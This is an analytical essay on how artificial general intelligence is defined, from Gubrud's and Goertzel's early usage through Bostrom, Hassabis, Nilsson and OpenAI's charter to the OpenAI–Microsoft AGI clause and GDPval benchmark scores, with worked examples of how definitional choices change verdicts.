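# Definitions of AGI, from all human cognitive work to what a drunk person at a bar can do

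## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Nearly everyone agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do many kinds of task instead of one or a few, but people disagree about how many kinds it must do and how well. Definitions range from ones that no human being would meet to ones that the chatbots of several years ago already met. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human capabilities "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks", but notes that definitions vary.

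The variation in definitions matters because several companies have announced that they intend to build AGI, and forecasters publish dates for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about those dates to differences of definition. Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI may give dates twenty years apart because they define AGI differently.

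### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about weapons that Mark Gubrud wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make any stand-off between roughly equal powers unstable. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that gather general knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise take a human mind. His examples range from organising a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud did not require consciousness, or any competence beyond what the job needed. He also doubted that machines would pause at the human level, because a system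 that merely reproduced human intelligence would never tire, and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling.

Nobody adopted the phrase. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and could not settle on a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial; he conceded in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that narrow AI is real AI too. When he emailed friends for a better title, Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

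The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a contrast with narrow AI, which plays chess or filters spam and does nothing else. An early MIRI post shows that the contrast was never only about the number of skills. It describes a "Kludge AI", made by combining the best narrow programs of the day, that would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Some people have a rather similar profile. But the Kludge AI could not apply what it had learned in one field to another, or cope with a problem its builders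 had not foreseen, so MIRI did not count it as general.

This was good enough as a label for a research ambition, but it is a poor guide for deciding whether a particular machine qualifies.

### Four choices

Anyone who defines AGI by comparison with people makes four choices, whether or not they state them. The first is the person used for comparison, who may be the best expert in a field, a skilled worker, a typical adult or someone impaired. The second is the range of tasks, which may be all cognitive work, paid work, a list of tests or just conversation. The third is the test conditions, which cover how long the machine may take and at what cost, which tools and how much human help it gets, whether it must learn on the job, and how often it may fail. The fourth is the rule for combining results on many tasks into one verdict, which may require success on every task, on most of them or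 on average.

METR's working definition is AI that does the "vast majority" of non-physical work as well as an expert would, even complex projects that last months. This settles most of these choices: the comparison person, the range of work, the share of that work the AI must do, and a test condition (the months-long project). The main thing it leaves out is cost.

"Human-level", by contrast, settles almost nothing. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and that there is no agreed set of tasks, way to combine scores or resource budget. Humans would also fail any formal test of generality, since we are very bad at large-scale arithmetic. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more practical objection that a definition of the form "exceeds humans on most cognitive tasks" lets whoever claims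 to have built AGI pick both the tasks and the humans.

A hypothetical system shows how much each choice matters. It is tested on 100 types of desk task, scored so that a typical adult gets 100 points on each. The system gets 130 points on 90 types and 20 points on the other ten. It matches the best specialist on only 15 types, and it has no body.

| Definition applied | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
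| Typical adult, most task types | 90 of 100 | Passes |
| Typical adult, every task type | 90 of 100 | Fails |
| Typical adult, average of at least 100 | (90 × 130 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 119 | Passes |
| Same average, no credit above 100 on any task | (90 × 100 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 92 | Fails |
| Best specialist, most task types | 15 of 100 | Fails |
| Typical adult, most task types, with 100 physical types added | 90 of 200 | Fails |

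The system is the same in every row. The two averages differ only in whether doing very well at one task can make up for doing very badly at another, a detail one-line definitions rarely include.

Now suppose the system must work unaided for a week on a job with 100 steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and a single uncorrected error ruins the result, it succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If a typical adult usually completes such a week, the system falls short on all 100 task types, so it meets neither the "most tasks" nor the "every task" standard. With a colleague checking the work every 20 steps, each stretch is error-free about 82% of the time, and the colleague can fix the errors in the rest, so the job gets done. A system that caught its own errors would do far better alone, so the failure is possible but not certain. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) similarly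 argued that a language model might one day equal people at almost any individual cognitive task and still be "as dumb as a brick" if put to work in an office.

People disagree, often without saying so, about the conditions under which a system should be tested. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd considers the argument that today's models already have the raw intelligence and lack only scaffolding, the surrounding software that turns a model into an agent able to act. He thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill, and that even if they weren't, scaffolding nobody has built yet is part of what is missing. Others focus on learning. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. By that measure, a system that already knew everything on a test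 would show very little intelligence by passing it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which criticises each of the popular definitions it reviews, notes as a difficulty for Chollet that he himself calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense".

Choosing which tasks a definition of AGI covers is partly a judgment about which tasks are worth doing. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out that OpenAI's charter treats other work as less important by referring to "economically valuable work". They also point out that Google DeepMind's levels of AGI leave out physical tasks without explanation, although these look no harder to test than mental ones. Some ranges are still better than others. An economist who wants to predict wages, for example, has a reason to count paid work. Someone who defines AGI for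 a particular purpose can at least say whether the range of tasks fits it, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does something like this by splitting the concept in two. It uses "AGI" for human-level cognition and "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people do.

### Stricter, weaker and neither

Some pairs of AGI definitions can be ranked exactly by how hard they are to meet. Definition A is weaker than definition B if every possible system that meets B also meets A, but some possible systems that meet A do not meet B. For example, "matches a typical adult on most of these 100 tasks" is weaker than "matches a typical adult on all of them".

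Many pairs of definitions have no such relation, because each includes systems that the other excludes. MIRI's post lists four tests for AGI in "(apparent) increasing order of difficulty". The first is a version of the Turing test in which a program has to fool half the judges over a 30-minute conversation. The second is the coffee test, in which a robot has to go into an average American house, find the machine and the coffee, and work out how to make a cup. A household robot that cannot chat could pass the coffee test and fail the Turing test, and a chatbot could do the opposite. The coffee test requires a body but only skills that most adults have. DeepMind's levels require more skill but no body, so a system could qualify by outperforming every human at non-physical tasks even if it could not lift a kettle.

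Mathematicians call a relation like this, which ranks some pairs but not others, a partial order. MIRI's list is instead a prediction about which test machines would pass first, and such predictions have a bad record. According to the same post, leading AI researchers thought in 1958 that a successful chess machine would have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Machines later beat the best human players, but this did not bring AGI.

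If a definition of AGI requires a system to do every task, adding tasks can only make the definition stricter. But if it requires only most tasks, adding easy ones can make it looser. For example, a system that can do 40 of 100 tasks fails, but if 100 easy tasks are added and it can do all of them, it passes with 140 of 200. Any single ranking of AGI definitions from strictest to weakest is therefore rough.

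### Breadth and skill

Generality and level of skill are separate dimensions. Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Years earlier, Goertzel had similarly distinguished the "generality" of an intelligence from its "degree", and had noted that no real-world intelligence is totally general. People have lately blurred the distinction, and many now use "AGI" to mean something closer to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field.

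Generality also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that DeepMind's scheme grades performance finely but classifies generality only as "narrow" or "general". They proposed five levels of generality instead, with the full range of human cognitive tasks at the top.

A system's breadth isn't entirely separate from its competence, because counting the tasks it can do requires deciding how well it must do them. An early language model could write a sonnet, a legal letter and a sorting program, all poorly. It was general if poor work counts, but it could do rather little if the work has to be competent. Much of the dispute over whether early chatbots were AGI is about what standard to require.

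### Why the disputes grow as systems improve

Better machines have not settled what counts as AGI, because the definition becomes less clear as the goal gets closer. People can work toward a distant goal without agreeing on its exact boundary, just as a driver three hundred miles from London doesn't need to know where the city begins. As machines approach AGI, there is more room to disagree about whether they have reached it.

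Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes the same change. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and a loose reference to it was enough when AGI was far off. Had AI progressed smoothly, from mouse to chimp to human or from preschooler to PhD, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the vagueness would have mattered little. Instead, AI systems are far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others, so they meet some definitions years before others. Every serious definition excludes a pocket calculator and would include a machine better than everyone at everything. People disagree about the systems in between, including today's AI.

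In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AGI will arrive at a particular moment. If AGI were such a momentous threshold, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when someone has crossed it? In their view, a company's declaration that it has built AGI, on whatever definition, gives businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither of two prominent claims of AGI made that September specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

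That omission lets people make the error of switching definitions, where they show that AGI exists in one sense and then draw a conclusion that holds only in another. For example, someone might argue that a chatbot is AGI because it can talk about anything, and then that most jobs are about to vanish because AGI, by definition, can do them.

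## All cognitive work a human can do, and superintelligence

The strictest standards for machine intelligence require a machine to think far better than any human. These standards don't use the term AGI, but one of its most common definitions, a machine that can do any cognitive task a human can, is almost as strict.

### Machines that outclass everyone

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To meet this definition, a machine must far outperform the best person at every intellectual activity. Good used the definition to argue that such a machine could design even better machines.

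In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The word "practically" allows a few exceptions, so a machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except writing jokes would meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's. Bostrom left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it is made of, so a network of computers could qualify. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, although they do things no individual can. They are not intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

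In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters. Because this version no longer mentions the best humans, read literally it would include a machine that greatly exceeded only ordinary people, though he probably didn't mean that.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Powerful AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, mathematics and writing. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with a screen, a keyboard and an internet connection, and do it more skillfully than the most capable humans. It works on its own for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through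 a computer. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's definition of powerful AI is neither stricter nor weaker than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a system could meet either one without meeting the other. A machine far cleverer than anyone, but which needed so much computing power that a whole datacentre could run only one copy at human speed, would be a superintelligence but not powerful AI. A model slightly better than the best humans, with millions of fast copies, would be powerful AI, but no single copy would be a superintelligence. Much of the capability Amodei describes comes from the number and speed of the copies. One million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking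 as ten million people. At ten to a hundred times human speed, a single copy would finish a forty-hour job in between 24 minutes and four hours, unless it had to wait for something in the physical world.

To describe the dangers, Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". His definition also puts the system ahead of the most capable humans, but doesn't specify by how much. His worries may well apply to a system that is only slightly ahead, but he would have to argue for that separately.

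There is no good evidence that any system of late 2026 meets these definitions. In January, Amodei was still writing about powerful AI as a future system. Goertzel tried OpenAI's Astra model in September and told Musser that it only did things he could do on his own, but faster. One user's impression is weak evidence, but a machine that met Good's definition would have done things he couldn't.

### Matching the best person at every task

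Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for something only a little less demanding. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him defining it as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". The system must be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, rather than just solve a hard equation. It must also be able to create a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. Hassabis also includes the physical skill of elite athletes.

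Kantrowitz suggested that anything able to do all this would count as superintelligence. "Of course not", Hassabis replied, because individual humans have come up with new theories. He reserves the term for systems that can do things no human brain can, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging in weather satellites.

It's true that for each item on Hassabis's list, some human has done it. But no human has done all of them. Suppose the world contained only three people, with these scores out of 100:

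| | Mathematics | Fiction | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 95 | 30 | 40 |
| Novelist | 20 | 95 | 45 |
| Diplomat | 35 | 40 | 95 |
| Average of the three | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Score needed to do any task a human can do | 95 | 95 | 95 |

A machine that does anything a human can do has to match the mathematician at mathematics, the novelist at fiction and the diplomat at negotiation. In symbols, if s(p, t) is person p's score on task t, the machine needs at least the maximum of s(p, t) over all people p, for every t. The diplomat has the highest average in the table, about 57, while the machine needs 95 on every task. Adding people to the table can raise these requirements but never lower them, and adding skills brings in new specialists to match. With eight billion people and every cognitive skill included, the machine has to match the best person at each skill.

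Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and Hassabis's definition of AGI both use the best human performance in each field as the standard. They differ only in that Hassabis's AGI has to reach it in every field, while Bostrom's superintelligence has to be well above it in practically every field.

Even the margin would probably not last long, because AI systems improve unevenly. A system might score 140 in mathematics, 120 in fiction and 90 in negotiation. It wouldn't be AGI by Hassabis's definition, because the diplomat would still beat it at negotiation. If its developers raised its negotiation score to 95, it would qualify, but by then it would be far beyond any human at the other two. A chart from the research group AI Impacts illustrates the same point, showing the first system to reach human level at everything as well above human level at most things. This is a prediction about how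 engineers will reach AGI, and it could be wrong. Someone could in principle build a machine that only equals the best human at every task and works at human speed for a specialist's salary. That machine would be AGI but not superintelligence, though it would be an odd outcome.

One objection is that the three people in the table already have 95 in everything between them, and nobody calls a committee superintelligent. Part of the answer, as in Bostrom's remark about companies, is that a committee has to pass information between people, so it does badly at a task that needs mathematics and negotiation in the same minute. This answer is weaker for machines, which can exchange information much faster. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can collectively do more than any one model. Amodei's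 definition explicitly allows for groups of copies tuned for particular tasks. Under Bostrom's, whether a society of agents counts would depend on whether it behaved as one intellect.

In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and that can also learn new skills and transfer them to new fields. "No human has this type of intelligence", he writes, but large collections of top experts would have it if someone could combine them. He asks readers to picture the ten most competent people they know of rolled into one, who also speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

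Aguirre's solution is to grade the term. The upper part of his table of AI types runs as follows:

| Aguirre's term | Related term | What the system does | His examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive general-purpose AI | Weak AGI | Tasks at average human level, sometimes better | OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive general-purpose AI | Partial AGI | Most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with tools, in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences |
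| Full AGI | Superhuman general-purpose AI | Roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, autonomously | None |
| Superintelligence | Highly superhuman general-purpose AI | Far more than humans in all domains, outperforming collective human expertise | None |

The examples are several generations old by late 2026, but the grades are still useful because they distinguish between the average person, the expert, and experts combined. They also show disagreement over where superintelligence starts, since Aguirre compares it with humanity's collective expertise and Bostrom with the best individual brains. A machine that was much better than the best human in every field, but less capable than a large research community, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition and only a full AGI by Aguirre's. Aguirre's "bare baseline" for superintelligence, a large number of AGIs running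 at 100 times human speed and coordinating well, is close to Amodei's country of geniuses.

"Any task a human can do" is also very hard to test. *The Relativity of AGI* objects that "human-level" specifies neither the tasks nor the resources, and the objection applies here too. Hassabis's own examples show the difficulty. Most physicists never produce a new theory of physics, so if a machine tried for a year and failed, we would learn very little about whether it could. We would learn more if it succeeded, but physicists might take years to agree that it had.

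### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, took a more practical approach and defined what humans can do by the jobs they hold. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In the passage the Foresight Institute quotes, AI programs pass if they can perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably.

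*Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* uses a sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 (Nilsson, 2008). The sample includes financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, and marriage and family counselor, as well as roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. At least eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual, so a system without a body could do at most 14 (64%), however intelligent it was.

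The employment test compares the machine with someone who does the job acceptably, such as a fairly mediocre paralegal. This makes it much less demanding than Hassabis's definition, at least in the version that includes physical skill. A machine that matched the best human at everything could do all the jobs on Nilsson's list, except any that customers insist on giving to a person, but a machine could do every job acceptably without being able to come up with anything like general relativity. If Hassabis's definition covers only cognitive tasks, neither standard is weaker, because a machine could reason as well as Einstein and still be unable to clean a hotel room.

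Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult and that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought "human-level AI" meant, since people already do every one of them. This is a good answer to anyone who uses "human-level" to mean something easier. But by "humans" Nilsson, like Hassabis, means humanity as a whole. No one person does all these jobs, which include roofer's helper, geographer and 1,500 others. The employment test therefore also requires a machine to match a population, though one of competent workers rather than geniuses.

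He was less clear about what would count as passing. His test covers the jobs humans do, and his reply defends automating "all" of them. But Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes another line from the same article, where he wrote that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". Automating most tasks is very different from automating all jobs, because a machine that could do 80% of the tasks in every occupation might be unable to do a single job without help.

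To run the test, someone would have to place machines in hundreds of occupations long enough for employers to judge them. Some of these jobs take people years of training and experience, so the tester would also have to decide how much training a machine gets, how much it may cost and how closely a person may supervise it. It is clear without running the test that the AI systems of late 2026 fail the "all jobs" version, because they can't do all the manual jobs. Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* that in February 2026 Hassabis was still predicting significant breakthroughs in robotics over the next two to three years.

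### Should a definition of AGI exclude most people?

Lenthall-Cleary thinks definitions like Hassabis's are bad. In *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, he argues that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that nearly all of them fail must describe something else. "Anything a human can do on a computer" includes whatever Einstein could do, though it sounds like ordinary human ability. He calls the result an accidental sleight of hand, in which people present AGI as the human-level milestone and then say it is far off because current models fall short of a standard that almost no humans meet.

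He proposes other names. "Baby AGI" can solve novel problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average, and he says this clearly exists. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as a typical person but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to learn as it goes. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. A system as good as the best humans would be weak artificial superintelligence, and one far above them would be strong artificial superintelligence.

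One commenter reversed the title, arguing that a definition that includes most humans is the bad one, because everything interesting that humanity does is beyond most humans. The commenter added that people who discussed the dangers of AGI in the 15 years before language models meant machines with that kind of ability, not current AI. Lenthall-Cleary answered that those discussions were about superintelligence. Bostrom's book has the word in its title, and *AI 2027* attributes human extinction to superintelligence, not to AGI.

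Lenthall-Cleary is right about the sleight of hand, which consists of switching definitions, and mostly right about the history. Gubrud's 1997 definition did not require genius. By 1998, Bostrom was using a separate word for machines beyond the best humans. Musser writes that the pioneers of AGI expected it to turn into superintelligence later, which only makes sense if the two were different.

But his rule is too strong, because a definition of a kind of machine doesn't have to include people. If someone wants to know when machines could take over frontier research, the best researchers are the right comparison, even though most people couldn't meet that standard. He has shown, though, that such a standard shouldn't be called "human-level".

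The rule is also a problem for his own strong AGI. Suppose that "everything the average person can do" means reaching the average score on every task. Most people would then fail, even though the standard on each task is ordinary. In the table above, each of the three people falls below the average (50, 55 and 60) on two of the three skills. Half of all people reach the median on any one task, so if performance on different tasks were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would reach it on all of ten tasks (0.5^10). People who are good at one cognitive task tend to be good at others, so the true share would be higher, but it would still fall as the list grew. Lenthall-Cleary could avoid this by requiring most tasks instead of all, or by keeping only his weak and baby versions, which are based on reasoning rather than a list of tasks.

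The commenter overlooks how much societies achieve through ordinary people who divide up the work and build on what others have learned, even if most of them couldn't do the interesting things on their own. A million cheap copies of an average office worker would matter a great deal even if none of them ever had an original idea. So a machine could be important without matching an exceptional person, although it would probably have to match one to do what Hassabis wants.

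Other comments were about training. One commenter pointed out that most people don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play a passable game, and suggested comparing the machine with a median person who has had a month's training in the task. Lenthall-Cleary accepted something similar, provided the machine gets the same training as the person. This is an improvement for Chollet's reason, which is that it tests learning as well as knowledge.

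### What Hassabis says is missing

Learning on the job is also first on Hassabis's list of what AI still lacks. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that learning is "almost a defining feature" of AGI, because by "general" he means able to learn across any domain. Developers train a language model and then freeze it. It can look something up and use the answer, but this doesn't change the model, so the next conversation starts with the same one. Software can save notes and feed them back in, and Google's first attempts at personalisation similarly give the model access to the user's data. Hassabis wants experience to change the model itself, which he said nobody had worked out how to do. DeepMind's game-playing programs did learn from their own play, but he did not know whether the technique would work in the real world, which is far more complex than a game.

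Hassabis also wanted better long-term planning and better memory, including the brain's ability to keep only what is important. In Delhi the following month, he added consistency. According to Sharma, his example was that systems that can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still get elementary problems wrong if someone poses them in a certain way. Human experts don't usually fail at easy versions of problems in their own field, and Hassabis thinks a truly general system wouldn't either.

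The list had barely changed by April, when Hassabis gave an interview to the start-up investor Y Combinator. *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the published interview, again lists continual learning, long-term reasoning and memory, and a Korean translation, *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*, also includes consistency. In January he had leaned towards thinking that AGI would need one or two big new ideas to fill these gaps, but in April he put the chance at about half. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that by October he had also brought his forecast forward.

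These are Hassabis's judgments from interviews, not measurements, and he runs a company whose main rival would like people to agree that AGI has already been achieved. They are still relevant to Lenthall-Cleary's complaint, because only the demand for a new Einstein or Mozart compares machines with geniuses. Most people can learn from experience, remember what matters and avoid failing at easy versions of what they do well. If Hassabis is right that today's systems lack these abilities, they would also fall short of Lenthall-Cleary's strong AGI.

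## Most economically valuable work

Nilsson judged machines by the jobs people hold, and the AI industry's best-known definition is also based on work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is easier to meet than Hassabis's definition, because most paid work doesn't require the abilities of an Einstein or a Mozart. But every part of the phrase is open to interpretation.

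### What the words require

"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person to guide it at every step, but the charter doesn't say how much autonomy is enough. It could mean finishing an assigned task without help or, what is far harder, holding a job for a year and deciding each day what to do. METR's working definition is clearer because it includes complex projects that last months.

"Outperform humans" is ambiguous about which humans and in what respect. An AI that drafted slightly worse contracts than a lawyer for a thousandth of the price would outperform the lawyer on value for money but not on quality, and many clients would choose it. If "outperform" refers to quality, an AI that drafted equally good contracts wouldn't meet the definition either.

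"Economically valuable" presumably means that someone pays for the work. Nothing in the charter excludes physical work, so building, cleaning and nursing should count. The definition also needs to specify when the work is done. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines now outperform people at most of that work, but nobody considers those machines AGI. So the charter must mean the work people do at some later time. If it means the work people do when the AI is tested, the standard will keep changing, because people move to other work as machines take over what they did before. Using a fixed list of jobs, such as those of 2018, would avoid this.

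The definition also doesn't require generality. It refers to "systems" in the plural, so under a literal reading, 800 narrow programs, each better than people at one occupation, would qualify. They would be a larger version of MIRI's Kludge AI. OpenAI surely didn't intend this, and its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That version restores generality but drops autonomy and work, so a brilliant system that only answered questions might meet it and still fail the charter's definition.

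### Most of what?

"Most" looks like the clearest word in the charter's definition, but it gives different verdicts depending on what one counts. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours, and an AI system outperforms people in three of its five occupations:

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Total wages per hour | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
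| Manual worker | 45 | $20 | $900 | No |
| Manager | 10 | $60 | $600 | No |
| Clerk | 15 | $20 | $300 | Yes |
| Accountant | 15 | $40 | $600 | Yes |
| Programmer | 15 | $80 | $1,200 | Yes |

If "most" means more than half, the verdicts are:

| Way of counting | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 3 of 5 (60%) | Passes |
| Hours worked | 45 of 100 (45%) | Fails |
| Wages paid | $2,100 of $3,600 (58%) | Passes |
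| Hours worked, without physical work | 45 of 55 (82%) | Passes |
| Occupations, with manual workers split into builders, cleaners and carers | 3 of 7 (43%) | Fails |

The last row shows that counting occupations is a bad idea, because the verdict changes when a statistician relabels some workers, even if their work stays the same. Counting hours or wages avoids this problem. Wages are the more natural reading of "economically valuable", but they make an hour of programming count four times as much as an hour of clerical work, which favours systems that are good at well-paid desk jobs. Hours are the better measure for someone worried about unemployment.

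The example also assumes that the system can do either all of a job or none of it. If it could do only part of every job, counting tasks and counting whole jobs would give different results, as with Nilsson's employment test.

### The contract with Microsoft

For several years, the date of AGI had legal consequences for OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts in July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

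Willison points out that a contract like that needs a more concrete definition than the charter's. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had apparently agreed on one in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

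The profit threshold was a different test from the charter's, not a more exact version of it. A very good advertising system might make $100 billion without being able to do most work, while a system that could do most work might make much less if competitors sold something just as good for very little. METR lists the threshold among definitions that focus on economic effects instead of capabilities. The threshold also required judgment, because the reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, and the companies could have disagreed about profits that nobody had yet made.

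Under a new agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement didn't include the definition the panel would use. Verification would end the share of revenue OpenAI paid to Microsoft, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it. But Microsoft no longer stood to lose all its rights. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and would lose its rights to confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

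In February 2026 the two companies wrote in a joint statement, which OpenAI (2026) published, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with no such condition in its published terms:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
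| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models for developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | On any cloud |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, so this is an inference, but it is probably correct, since it is hard to see what a declaration of AGI could still trigger under those terms.

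Both companies might want more certainty partly because of the money involved. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 30, 2026, although the split between revenue share and cloud services isn't public.

OpenAI also puts less emphasis on the term than it used to. In August 2025, when the Microsoft contract still depended on AGI, chief executive Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. He and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since set a goal of having a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds that the principles Altman published in 2026 emphasize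 AGI less than the charter does.

### Grading professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. It covers 44 occupations, the mainly digital ones with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of US GDP. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. The 44 are only about 5% of the 831 occupations in the wage data, but the people in them earn $3 trillion a year, so whether "most" is counted by occupations or by wages matters in practice as well as in toy examples.

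Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, legal document or slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human professional. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties.

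In that first round, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A second professional exactly as good as the first would win or tie only somewhat more than half the time, depending on how often graders called a tie. So by this measure, several models already outperform experienced professionals at desk work. But OpenAI reported these scores for its own product, and a score of 85% doesn't mean the model can do 85% of the work in those occupations.

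Each occupation contributes the same number of tasks, so the score is closer to a count of occupations than to a share of hours or wages. It also hides large differences between sectors. In the first round, the strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors. The grading is also noisy. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess which work was the model's because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

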